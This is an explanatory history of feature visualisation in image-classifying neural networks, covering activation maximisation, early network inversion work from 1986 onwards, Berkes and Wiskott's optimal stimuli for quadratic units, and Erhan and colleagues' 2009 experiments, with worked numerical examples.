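# Origins and aims of feature visualisation experiments in neural networks

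## What a network detects, and how an image can be changed to increase it

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for finding out what parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of the network, makes or alters an image so that this part responds more strongly, and looks at the result. If the image fills with feathers, the part probably has something to do with feathers. Neuroscientists had run the same kind of search on living brain cells for decades, and a few researchers tried it on small artificial networks in the 1980s. Feature visualisation reached a wide public when *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented the Google procedure soon known as DeepDream, which amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in a photograph.

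### Units, layers and weights

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score for each category on a fixed list. Each pixel is represented by three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

A neural network turns those numbers into scores through many small calculations of the same kind. Each calculation is done by a *unit*, or artificial neuron. The unit multiplies each input by a number, the *weight* for that input, and adds up the products, usually along with a constant (the bias). It then passes the total through a simple fixed function, and the result is the unit's *activation*. A common choice is max(0, x), the "rectified linear unit" or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this, any stack of weighted sums would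 be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

Units at the same depth form a *layer*. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, the second from the activations of the first, and so on up to a last layer with one unit per category. The standard example is the network later known as AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has eight layers of weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, and several visualisation experiments used close relatives of it. Networks soon got deeper. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers.

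Both are *convolutional networks*. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer beneath, and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a *filter* or *kernel*. The kernel in effect slides across the image, producing a weighted sum at each stop, and the resulting grid of activations is a *feature map*, or channel. This design rests on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting elsewhere, and it greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it uses 363 weights per kernel and about 35,000 in total. A single unit connected to every number in the image would need 150,528 weights.

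After some of the convolutional layers, AlexNet applies *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. This makes later layers depend less on the exact position of a pattern. The top three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. A final step converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

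### Training on ImageNet

Training sets the network's weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues started them at small random values, then adjusted them by training on labelled photographs from ImageNet.

ImageNet is a collection of images sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The relevant subset is the one used for an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that from 2012 to 2014 its training set held 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture matched its label. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images themselves, they found five wrong labels. Dog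 breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, an imbalance that matters when looking at pictures made from networks trained on this set.

In each step of training, the program runs a batch of images (128 for AlexNet) through the network and computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the correct labels get low probabilities. It then uses *backpropagation*, which applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly, to work out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through the training set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. In the 2012 competition, their best entry, an average over seven networks, left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

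The labels apply only to the network's output. A photograph is labelled "goldfish", with no mention of fins, scales or water, and nothing in the training procedure specifies what the units in the middle of the network should respond to. Researchers have to find out after training what those units detect. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this ignorance "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and complained that it left the design of better models to trial and error.

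### Why the first layer makes pictures and the others do not

The first layer's kernels are easy to inspect. Each is an array of 11 by 11 by 3 numbers, the same shape as a tiny colour picture, so it can be printed as one, with each weight shown as an amount of red, green or blue. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who had split their network across two processors, printed all 96 kernels. Most are stripes at various angles and spacings, and others are coloured blobs. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the kernels on one processor came out nearly colourless and those on the other coloured.

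Among image patches of equal overall strength, a unit's weighted sum is largest for the patch whose pattern of light and dark matches the pattern of its weights. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) say in their lecture slides, *Understanding How ConvNets See*, that the unit is most active when the input looks like the weight matrix. The printed kernel therefore shows both the unit's weights and the pattern that activates it most.

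This does not work for the second layer. A second-layer kernel in AlexNet measures 5 by 5 by 48, and each of the 48 channels is the feature map of a first-layer kernel rather than a colour, so the whole kernel cannot be printed as one colour image. One could print each channel as a separate grey square, but a bright dot in the seventeenth would mean only that the kernel responds more strongly to whatever first-layer kernel seventeen detects at that spot. Third-layer kernels have 256 input channels, each standing for something one would first have to decode. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which make sense only to a reader who knows what the stored values stand for.

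An obvious fix is to multiply the weights of successive layers together to get a single set that runs from the deep unit back towards the pixels. Voss and colleagues do this and find it useful, but the multiplication ignores the nonlinearities between layers, and sometimes a unit's response depends on them. They describe units in GoogLeNet that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The multiplied weights for such a unit show almost no link to the fine-texture units two layers back, even though the link is strong. Fine texture raises the activation in one arrangement and lowers it in the other, so the two contributions cancel in the product.

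For this reason, looking at features was common practice but "mostly limited to the 1st layer", as Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013. The experiments on deeper units are all ways around this obstacle.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

Even if a deep unit's weights are unreadable, researchers can still study its behaviour by experiment. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted in the slides accompanying their paper that a network computes a differentiable function of its input. The calculus that gives the effect of each weight on the loss can therefore also give the effect of each pixel on any chosen activation. The *input gradient* is the list of these effects, with one rate for every number in the image. A large positive entry for a pixel's red value means that a little more red there would raise the activation.

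Training and visualisation use this machinery in opposite ways. In training the images stay as they are and the weights move. In visualisation the weights stay as they are and the image moves. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the second process as a rule for getting from one version of the image to the next:

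new image = old image + step size × input gradient

One repeats this until the activation reaches a chosen level or the allotted number of steps runs out. The procedure has gone by the name *activation maximisation* since Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave it a general statement. With the weights fixed, find

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

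Here x is the image, h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and "arg max" stands for the x at which h(x) is largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which measures the image's overall strength, and ρ is the strength the experimenter allows. Without this constraint, the activation of a simple unit would have no maximum, because doubling every pixel value would double the weighted sum, and the doubling could be repeated without limit.

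A case with two pixels can be done by hand. Let the unit have weights (3, 4) and no bias, so that h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and let the image have norm 1. The input gradient is (3, 4) whatever the image, because each extra bit of the first pixel adds three times as much to the sum and each extra bit of the second adds four times as much. Start from the image (1, 0), where the activation is 3. A step of size 0.1 along the gradient adds (0.3, 0.4) and gives (1.3, 0.4). This image is too strong, with a norm of about 1.36, so divide by that to get back to norm 1. The result is roughly (0.96, 0.29), and its activation is about 4.04. Further steps continue the climb:

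| Steps taken | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

The image converges to the weight vector, scaled down from length 5 to length 1. A weighted sum equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between them, so with both lengths fixed, the sum can increase only if the angle shrinks. For first-layer units, activation maximisation therefore reproduces the kernel, which can be displayed faster directly from the weights.

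For deeper units, gradient ascent gives something new, but the result can depend on the starting image. A toy network from Guerzhoy and Zhang's slides shows why. It has three pixels and one two-pixel filter, which the network applies first to pixels 1 and 2 and then to pixels 2 and 3. Each sum goes through a ReLU, and a unit on top takes the larger of the two results. Suppose the filter again has weights (3, 4). At the image (1, 0, 0), the first sum is larger, the gradient of the top unit is (3, 4, 0), and the ascent ends at (0.6, 0.8, 0) with activation 5. At (0, 0, 1), the second sum is larger, the gradient is (0, 3, 4), and the ascent ends at (0, 0.6, 0.8), also with activation 5. The two final images are equally good answers, but their average, rescaled to norm 1, reaches only about 4.30. If the starting image makes both sums negative, both ReLUs give zero, so the gradient is zero and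 gradient ascent cannot start.

So the gradient of a deep unit depends on the current image, and the final image can depend on the starting one. The problem is non-convex, so following the gradient uphill leads at best to a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere. AlexNet has hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, compared with two ReLUs and one choice of maximum in the toy network.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual choices for h: a unit at one position, a whole feature map, a whole layer (as in DeepDream), or the score for an output class.

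### Real images and synthetic ones

Researchers can study deep units without gradients by running a large collection of photographs through the network, recording the chosen unit's activation for each, and keeping those with the highest activations, typically the top nine. These are called *dataset examples*. Because they are real pictures, they cannot be artefacts of the search, and they show variety. Researchers can also look at photographs that excite the unit only moderately, which is harder to do with synthesis.

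The images that excite a unit most can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Zeiler and Fergus found that the image patches that most excited one of their fifth-layer feature maps seemed to have little in common, but all had grass in the background. The image collection may also lack the image that would excite the unit most.

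A synthetic image starts without a branch, and a branch will appear only if drawing one raises the activation. Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthesis is that it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. The argument is a good one, but synthesis has drawbacks. A single run yields a single image, which may show only one of several things the unit responds to, and an unconstrained search usually ends in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that a person can't recognise as anything. Olah and colleagues therefore place the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained synthesis to dataset examples. In between are the *regularisers*, penalties or constraints that hold a synthetic image close to the statistics of natural ones. A stronger regulariser makes the result look more like a photograph, but it also increases the risk that the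 image will include the branch as well as the bird.

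## Optimal stimuli in neuroscience and the first inverted networks, 1986–2006

The search for the input that a unit responds to most has two sources older than deep learning. One is physiologists' experiments on nerve cells. The other is *network inversion*, the use of backpropagation from 1986 onwards to find inputs that produce a chosen output. Several of the researchers who inverted networks saw learning what the network had learned as a side benefit at best.

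### The stimulus a neuron responds to best

Physiologists usually study a cell in the visual cortex by showing the animal many patterns and recording how strongly the cell fires to each, because they cannot read the cell's weights or compute a gradient. The pattern that produces the strongest response is the cell's *optimal stimulus*.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel carried out the best-known searches of this kind, in the visual cortex of cats. In 1962 they described *simple cells*, which respond to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, and *complex cells*, which also respond to one angle but across a range of positions. They proposed that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to similar angles.

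The search needs a limit on the strength of the stimulus, and the kind of limit can change which stimulus is optimal. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, give the example of a striped pattern, whose stripes get fainter as it gets larger if the experimenter fixes the total energy. If the contrast is fixed instead, the pattern can grow indefinitely without fading.

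### Running a network backwards

Ronald Williams co-wrote the 1986 work that made backpropagation widely known. In a separate paper that year, *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) pointed out that a network links an input, a set of weights and an output. Running the network forwards gives the output, and training gives the weights. Backpropagation can also solve for the input if the error signal continues down to the input units.

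Williams tried this on a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech sounds. The original takes seven characters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. Williams's version had a window of three characters and learned only seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. He fixed the weights and ran the network in reverse to spell a word from its sounds. All the undetermined letter units started at the same low value, typically 0.1. After about 50 small adjustments, he took the letter with the highest value at each position as the network's answer.

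He chose words in which the spelling of the vowel often depends on the consonant after it, and presented their sounds one at a time. "Was" and "won" begin with the same two sounds, after which the guess for both was "wos". Further adjustment changed the o to an a when the final sound was /z/, but left it alone when the final sound was /n/. In every such test, the correct vowel was clearly the strongest candidate once the last consonant had been presented.

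Williams acknowledged that both the network and the problems were small. He hoped that one network might eventually handle production, comprehension and learning together. He did not use the method to find out what the hidden units detected.

### Inversion as a test of what a network has learned

That use came from Alexander Linden and J. Kindermann, at a research institute in Sankt Augustin, West Germany. According to Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, they rediscovered Williams's algorithm independently. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, set it out for any continuous multilayer network. The experimenter chooses a target t for the outputs o(x) and looks for an input x that makes the squared error small:

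E(x) = ½ Σ (tⱼ − oⱼ(x))²

Each step moves x slightly against the gradient of E. With a single output o and a target t above its current value, that gradient is −(t − o) times the gradient of o with respect to x, so the step goes in the same direction as a step of activation maximisation. The steps get shorter as the output nears the target, and the search ends there, whereas activation maximisation continues.

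Linden and Kindermann noted that the answer is not unique and depends on the starting point. For example, suppose the target output for the two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4) is 5. Every point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 meets this target. Searches from (0, 0) and (1, 0) both move along the direction (3, 4), but the first stops at (0.6, 0.8) and the second at (1.24, 0.32). Both inputs are correct, and neither is a better description of what the unit detects. Lu and colleagues observed that a given output generally has infinitely many inversions, and they called the ones that gradient descent finds "random inversions" because they depend mostly on the starting point.

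Linden and Kindermann listed feature detection and testing a network's reliability among the uses of inversion. In a companion paper, *Detection of Minimal Microfeatures by Internal Feedback*, Kindermann and Linden (1989) worked on feature detection in networks that recognise letters. They combined the error signal with "input decay", which pulls the input values towards zero, so that only the parts of the letter that mattered to the output would remain. They called these parts "minimal microfeatures", the subpatterns the network uses to tell one letter from another. Adding noise to the training data increased the number of microfeatures for a given pattern. Their stated aim was a system that could explain itself. Of all the inversion work of the 1980s, this comes closest to feature visualisation in purpose and method, since input decay acts as a regulariser.

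Linden described the reliability tests in *Re: Network Inversion*, a short history of the subject that he posted to the newsgroup comp.ai.neural-nets in August 1992 in reply to a request for references. He explained that inversion easily produces counterexamples, which are inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. A person can label these correctly and add them to the training set, which moves the boundary. Jenq-Neng Hwang and colleagues built a training method on this in 1990, called query learning.

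Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) report in *Network Inversion and Its Applications* that an early inversion study of digit recognition found networks that classified new digits well but often failed to reject random patterns. Their own experiments, more than three decades later, gave a similar result. Using standard datasets of digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs, they trained a second network to generate images that a classifier would put in a chosen class. The classifiers were confident about these images, even though they were "unlike anything the model was trained on".

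Much of the other work in Linden's history is about control. A network that has learned to predict the results of actions can be inverted by searching for the action whose predicted result comes closest to a goal. Sebastian Thrun, Knut Möller and Linden used this to plan several steps ahead, and tested it on following a target and balancing a pole on a cart. Others applied inversion to arm movements. Thrun and Möller, and separately Linden and a colleague, also inverted a network that estimated how well a system had learned its surroundings, to steer the system towards unfamiliar places. In all these cases the input was a command to carry out, so people did not need to recognise anything in it.

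By the mid-1990s, the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS) offered inversion as a menu item, and its source code credits the method to Kindermann and Linden. The manual page *The Algorithm* (1995) describes a search that starts from a uniform input and adjusts it until every output is within a set distance of its target. Because many inputs may qualify, the user can also specify a pattern that the result should stay close to. Favouring inactive inputs gives sparse pictures, such as the smallest set of active units with which a network still recognises the letter V.

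The manual also warns, on the page *Inversion Display*, that the algorithm is "very unstable". One run may converge while another with slightly different settings never does. A run can also look like a failure shortly before it converges. In the manual's sample log, the error is 0.4997 after 50 cycles and still 0.4990 after 250, then falls to zero by cycle 269.

Lu and colleagues had a more basic objection to keeping the answer close to a preferred pattern. If that pattern does not itself produce the target output, the search ends in a compromise that neither matches the pattern nor produces the target output exactly. They proposed requiring the exact target output and then choosing among the inputs that produce it, for instance by taking the one nearest to a reference pattern. This method takes more computing time and memory, and the problem may still have several local optima.

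A third approach was to skip the iterative search. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, offered a formula that computes an input directly from the output. Linden was doubtful, because many inputs can share one output and because, as he read it, the method left out the units' thresholds. Rossen's abstract addresses the first objection by singling out one inverse and describing directions in which it can be changed to get others. Later visualisation work, however, resembles the iterative search.

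### Creation by refinement

J. P. Lewis, at the New York Institute of Technology, wanted a computer to make new things. He argued that people can often judge a melody without being able to write down the rules for composing one. A network could learn this judgement from examples, and a search could then find inputs that score well. *Creation By Refinement* (Lewis, 1988) starts with a random "creation" and improves it by following the gradient of the error with respect to the inputs. Lewis justified this by noting that an input is equivalent to a weight on an imaginary extra unit with a constant value.

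Lewis's test used thirty five-note melodies, written by hand and marked as well formed or not. The well-formed ones moved mostly by repetition, steps, thirds and fifths, without too much motion or repetition. The network had seven inputs for each note, two hidden layers of 105 and 35 units, and one output that rated the melody. After about 4,700 presentations, its outputs for the training melodies were all within 0.2 of the correct value. Lewis then synthesised melodies, which favoured steps and the notes of simple chords, as the well-formed examples did. Most of the well-formed examples also began and ended on the same note, but the synthesised melodies did not reproduce this pattern. Lewis conceded that a conventional program could have done as well, although someone would have had to write it.

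Lewis also saw a problem that later recurred in image work. A network trained on the exclusive-or rule should output "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The training examples are the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which don't determine the output for other inputs. In Lewis's network, "true" covered roughly the whole diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), including (0.5, 0.5), so a search for a "true" input could end anywhere on it. His remedy was to add unwanted creations to the training set as counterexamples and retrain the network.

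Lewis (1991), in *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*, applied the method to images. He trained one network to judge doodles, each described by its curvature at 50 points, using very straight and very jumbled lines as bad examples. He repeatedly paused training to generate doodles, judged them himself and added them to the examples. For textures, he trained a network on fields of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a single circle placed at random. The resulting pattern was one of his few results that did not appear to imitate an existing filter. Training took hours or days and often failed for reasons he could not identify. He wrote that a network might in principle learn to recognise great paintings and then produce new ones, but that greatness may not be a visual property.

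### A model neuron whose optimum can be calculated

Williams was after a spelling, Lewis a melody, and the people working on control an action. Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott, theoretical biologists at Humboldt University in Berlin, wanted to compare artificial units with cells in the brain. They had trained units that they believed resembled complex cells, and needed to describe them in the terms that physiologists use. Their units compute

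g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

Here x is the list of N pixel values. The term fᵀx is a weighted sum of those values, with weights f, and c is a constant. H is a symmetric N-by-N table with a weight for each pair of pixels, so the first term adds up weighted products of pairs. These products let a unit respond when two pixels agree, whether both are bright or both dark, which a weighted sum of pixel values cannot do.

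To train the units, Berkes and Wiskott shifted, rotated and zoomed a window over natural pictures and scaled each view to 16 by 16 pixels. They reduced the 256 pixel values to 50 numbers and applied *slow feature analysis*. This method, which uses no labels, picks the functions whose outputs change as slowly as possible over the sequence, while requiring the outputs to have equal variance and be uncorrelated with one another.

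For the optimal stimulus, they maximise g(x) over all inputs of norm r. Erhan and colleagues put the same constraint on deeper networks three years later. For a quadratic unit, though, one does not need to climb step by step. At the maximum, the gradient Hx + f must point straight out from the origin, because otherwise a small move at constant norm would increase g. So

Hx + f = λx, which gives x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

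for some number λ, where I is the identity matrix. The *eigenvectors* of H are the patterns that H only stretches, and the *eigenvalues* are the factors by which it stretches them. At a maximum, λ cannot be smaller than the largest eigenvalue μ₁, and it is at most μ₁ + ‖f‖/r. In this range the norm of x falls steadily as λ grows. One can therefore home in on the right λ by repeatedly halving the interval, with no dependence on a starting image.

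The answer does depend on r, as a unit with two pixels shows. Let H have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let f = (0, 1), and let c = 0. Then

g(x) = 2x₁² + ½x₂² + x₂

The squared terms favour the first pixel, bright or dark, and the linear term favours a bright second pixel. With the norm fixed, x₁² equals r² − x₂², and substituting this gives

g = 2r² − 1.5x₂² + x₂

This is largest at x₂ = 1/3, if the norm allows the second pixel to reach that value. If r is less than 1/3, the best choice is to put the whole norm into the second pixel.

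| Norm r | Optimal stimulus | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0, 0.10) | 0.11 |
| 1/3 | (0, 0.33) | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | (±0.37, 0.33) | 0.67 |
| 1 | (±0.94, 0.33) | 2.17 |
| 10 | (±9.99, 0.33) | 200.17 |

The same unit appears to detect the second pixel when inputs are weak and the first pixel when they are strong. Above r = 1/3 there are also two equally good optima, and the interval-halving search fails, because f has no component along the first eigenvector. Changing f to (0.01, 1) would break the tie in favour of a bright first pixel.

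Berkes and Wiskott describe the same two extremes in general. The optimum points along f when r is small and approaches the first eigenvector of H when r is large. They usually set r to the average norm of the training inputs, to make the optimum about as strong as a typical input. The choice of r mattered less in their own units than in the two-pixel example, because the linear term was mostly small. At the optimal stimulus, the quadratic term contributed more than the linear one in all but the first two of the 50 units.

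For almost every unit, the optimal stimulus looked like a *Gabor wavelet*, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. This agrees with recordings from the primary visual cortex. The stimuli that lowered the output most were usually striped too. One unit responded to stripes at one angle and was inhibited by stripes at right angles to them. Like physiologists, Berkes and Wiskott could read a unit's preferred angle, stripe spacing and position from its optimal stimulus, then design further tests around these values.

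Any unit of this kind is equivalent to a small two-layer network, which takes several weighted sums of the pixels, squares them, and adds or subtracts the results along with the linear term. The weights are an unreliable guide to what the unit computes, because many different sets of first-layer weights give exactly the same output. When Berkes and Wiskott randomly mixed the weights of one unit in a way that left its output unchanged, the stripes became much harder to make out. The optimal stimulus stays the same under this mixing because it depends only on what the unit computes.

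### What can vary without much loss of response

A single optimal picture shows stripes in one position, so it cannot show that a complex cell, unlike a simple one, responds about equally to stripes in any position. In the standard model, a complex cell adds the squares of two weighted sums of the image. The two sets of weights form the same striped pattern, with one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Sliding the stripes in the image lowers one square and raises the other by about the same amount, so the total hardly changes.

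Berkes and Wiskott therefore also looked for *invariances*, changes to the optimal stimulus that barely affect the response. The strict definition, no change at all, turns out to be useless. At an optimum the output normally falls in every direction. At almost any other input of the same norm, there is an (N − 2)-dimensional surface of inputs with equal output, and most of the corresponding changes mean nothing to a human observer. They settled for the directions in which the output falls most slowly from its peak, as measured by the second derivative along the sphere of inputs with norm r. In a direction w of length 1, at right angles to the optimum x⁺, this is

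wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺)/r²

The second part is the same for every direction, so the slowest fall is in the direction where wᵀHw is largest.

They turned each invariance into a short film that moves away from the optimal input until the response drops below 80% of its maximum or the input vector has turned through 90 degrees. In one unit, the response was still 99.6% of its maximum after the stripes had slid far enough to turn the vector the full 90 degrees, but it fell below 80% at 55 degrees when the angle of the stripes changed. In other units, the films showed changes in size, position, stripe spacing or curvature.

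Some directions in which a unit's output changes slowly will turn up by chance, so they generated random quadratic units with the same average output and variance, and took 50,000 second derivatives from them for comparison. Against this baseline, 28% of the invariances were significant. The invariance to sliding the stripes was significant in all 50 units, as expected if the units behave like complex cells.

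The films are also relevant to how such pictures should be interpreted. Two earlier studies had displayed all the eigenvectors of similar units as "relevant features" and discarded some as unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott object that only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues can be interpreted as stimuli, and that the others are changes to apply to a stimulus. An eigenvector that looks like a meaningless smudge on its own may turn straight stripes into curved ones when added to the optimal stimulus.

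### Whether the optimum is typical

Berkes and Wiskott warned that the input that excites a unit most may hardly ever occur, in which case other inputs drive the unit far more often and may describe it better. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the first pixel is nearly always close to zero in natural images. Almost all the variation in the unit's output then comes from the second pixel, yet the optimal stimulus at norm 1 consists mostly of the first. Setting r to the average norm of real inputs does not prevent this, because random noise can have the same norm as a photograph.

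Berkes and Wiskott suggest comparing the response to the optimal stimulus with the unit's ordinary range of activity. If the response lies far outside that range, the stimulus may be "an atypical, artificial input that pushes the function in an uncommon state". Physiologists had reported a similar effect when they compared how neurons respond to natural scenes and to artificial stripes. Berkes and Wiskott conclude that describing a unit by its optimal stimulus is "at least incomplete".

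They nevertheless held that optimal stimuli "remain extremely informative in practice". The evidence for this is good for their own units, since the optimal stimuli matched recordings from real cells and the invariance films showed much of what a single picture omits. But these units are quadratic functions of only 50 numbers, for which the calculation finds the true maximum. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and later researchers had to test by experiment whether the optimal images for those networks are informative too.

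## Images made for single units in networks trained without labels, 2009–2012

In June 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, at the Université de Montréal, used a method they named activation maximisation to search for the inputs that most strongly activated single units in networks too deep for Berkes and Wiskott's exact calculation. Three years later a group from Google and Stanford applied the method to a far larger network, and newspapers printed the resulting picture of a cat. Both groups trained their networks on unlabelled images, so nobody had assigned any unit a category.

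### Comparing deep networks beyond the first layer

Until 2006, nobody knew how to efficiently train a densely connected network with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues then showed that it helps to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before any training with labels. Researchers soon had several ways of doing this and could compare them by their error rates. Erhan and colleagues also wanted to compare the deeper layers by eye, using a fast method that produces images and works on almost any neural network.

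They tried it on two kinds of network. One was the *deep belief net*, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each of which links a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units and learns which combinations of values are probable. Researchers train the first machine on images, fix its weights, train the next machine on the hidden values of the first, and so on. The finished stack can generate new images.

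The other kind was a *stacked denoising autoencoder*. An autoencoder learns to convert its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. In the denoising version, the program first corrupts the image, here by setting randomly chosen pixels to black or white, and the network learns to recover the original. This network also learns one layer at a time, but it has no comparable way to generate images.

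The experiments used 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, produced by randomly deforming a standard collection, and 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of nature. The digit networks were visualised before any training with labels, because one can't sample from a deep belief net after fine-tuning it with labels.

### Nine random starts for each unit

The search starts from an image whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1. The program takes a step along the input gradient, rescales the image to the average norm of the training images, and repeats this until the activation has almost stopped rising. Erhan and colleagues used "activation" to mean the unit's total input, before an S-shaped function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The same image maximises both the total input and the squeezed value, but the squeezed value has almost no gradient when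 the total input is far from zero.

One step size worked for all the units in a layer. The researchers let pixel values go outside the range of real images because they wanted something like a first-layer filter, which need not be a possible photograph. When they kept the values within that range for the digits, the results got worse.

They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar. They called this "very surprising", since a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image and could have many separate peaks. They wrote that either "we are consistently lucky" or the response of such units, at least in networks trained on these data, has something close to a single peak. If it does, one image would describe the unit well.

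Nine starts are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. All the pixels in a starting image are positive, so any two starts point in fairly similar directions, about 41 degrees apart on average, whereas two unrelated directions among hundreds of pixels would be nearly at right angles. All nine searches could have missed a peak far from where they started.

To check whether each pattern was specific to its unit, Erhan and colleagues also fed it to the other units and recorded their responses, correcting for units that respond to nearly everything. Each pattern mostly excited its own unit.

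In the networks trained on digits, some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits. In those trained on natural image patches, the autoencoder's upper layers had units for corners, among other things. The deep belief net's first-layer filters looked poor, without the clean, localised edges of the autoencoder's, but its second layer had units for edge-like patterns and striped gratings. Erhan and colleagues admitted that they might have dismissed the deep belief net if they had looked only at its first layer, which is a good argument for visualising higher layers.

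### Sampling and combining filters

The report compares activation maximisation with two other ways of picturing a unit. One, which works only for deep belief nets, is to fix a single hidden unit at 1, let the network generate images under that condition, and look at the samples or their average.

Sampling finds images that are common when the unit is on, while maximisation finds images that are likely to turn it on, and these can differ. Suppose a unit is on for 20% of all images. Type A images make up 20% of all images and 30% of those for which the unit is on. Type B images make up 1% of all images and 5% of those for which the unit is on. Samples will then contain six times as many As as Bs. But by Bayes' rule, the unit is on for 30% of As and for every B, so maximisation would produce a B. Erhan and colleagues showed that the two methods agree when the samples are concentrated tightly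 enough around one image.

In Erhan and colleagues' experiments, the methods usually gave different results. For the digit network, the samples looked like digits, and their average looked like one digit or two superimposed. Activation maximisation produced images more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because a sampled image also reflects all the other units that help generate it.

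Honglak Lee and colleagues had published the other method in 2008. It adds up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to a second-layer unit, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. Erhan and colleagues kept the 100 strongest connections, a number they chose by eye. The method is fast, but it ignores the nonlinearity between the layers.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let a second-layer unit add the outputs of two first-layer units with equal weight:

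h(x) = s(4x₁) + s(2x₂), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Combining the filters gives the direction (4, 2), or (0.89, 0.45) at norm 1, where the first pixel is twice as strong as the second and the activation is 1.68. The true optimum at norm 1 is about (0.65, 0.76), with activation 1.75, and there the second pixel is stronger. The first unit's output is already close to its ceiling of 1, so more of the first pixel adds little. Near x = 0, where neither unit is close to its ceiling, the gradient points along (4, 2). Erhan and colleagues noted this link between the methods.

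On the digit network, the combined filters seemed to show only parts of what activation maximisation found, and showed them less sharply. The researchers preferred activation maximisation but acknowledged that they had no objective measure of which picture was better.

### Larger patches and the claim to be first

When the natural patches were enlarged from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, searches from different starting points no longer converged to a single pattern. Sampling also failed, because the samples varied so much that their average was meaningless. The number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation, because the digit images had 784 pixels and the larger patches only 400. Erhan and colleagues attributed the failures to the complexity of the data. They suggested that digits and tiny patches are simple, and that it may be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-level unit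 once the images are larger. They hoped that convolutional networks would make the problem easier.

Erhan and colleagues described activation maximisation and sampling from a unit as "new (to the best of our knowledge)", but activation maximisation was only partly new. Berkes and Wiskott had already maximised a unit's response over inputs of fixed norm, and Williams, Lewis, and Linden and Kindermann had all used backpropagation to change an input while the weights stayed fixed. Erhan and colleagues' report cites none of this work. But those backpropagation experiments had set targets for output units, and Berkes and Wiskott's solution applied only to quadratic units. Erhan and colleagues gave a general method for any unit in any layer and tested it on units several layers up. Nguyen and colleagues credit them with introducing activation maximisation.

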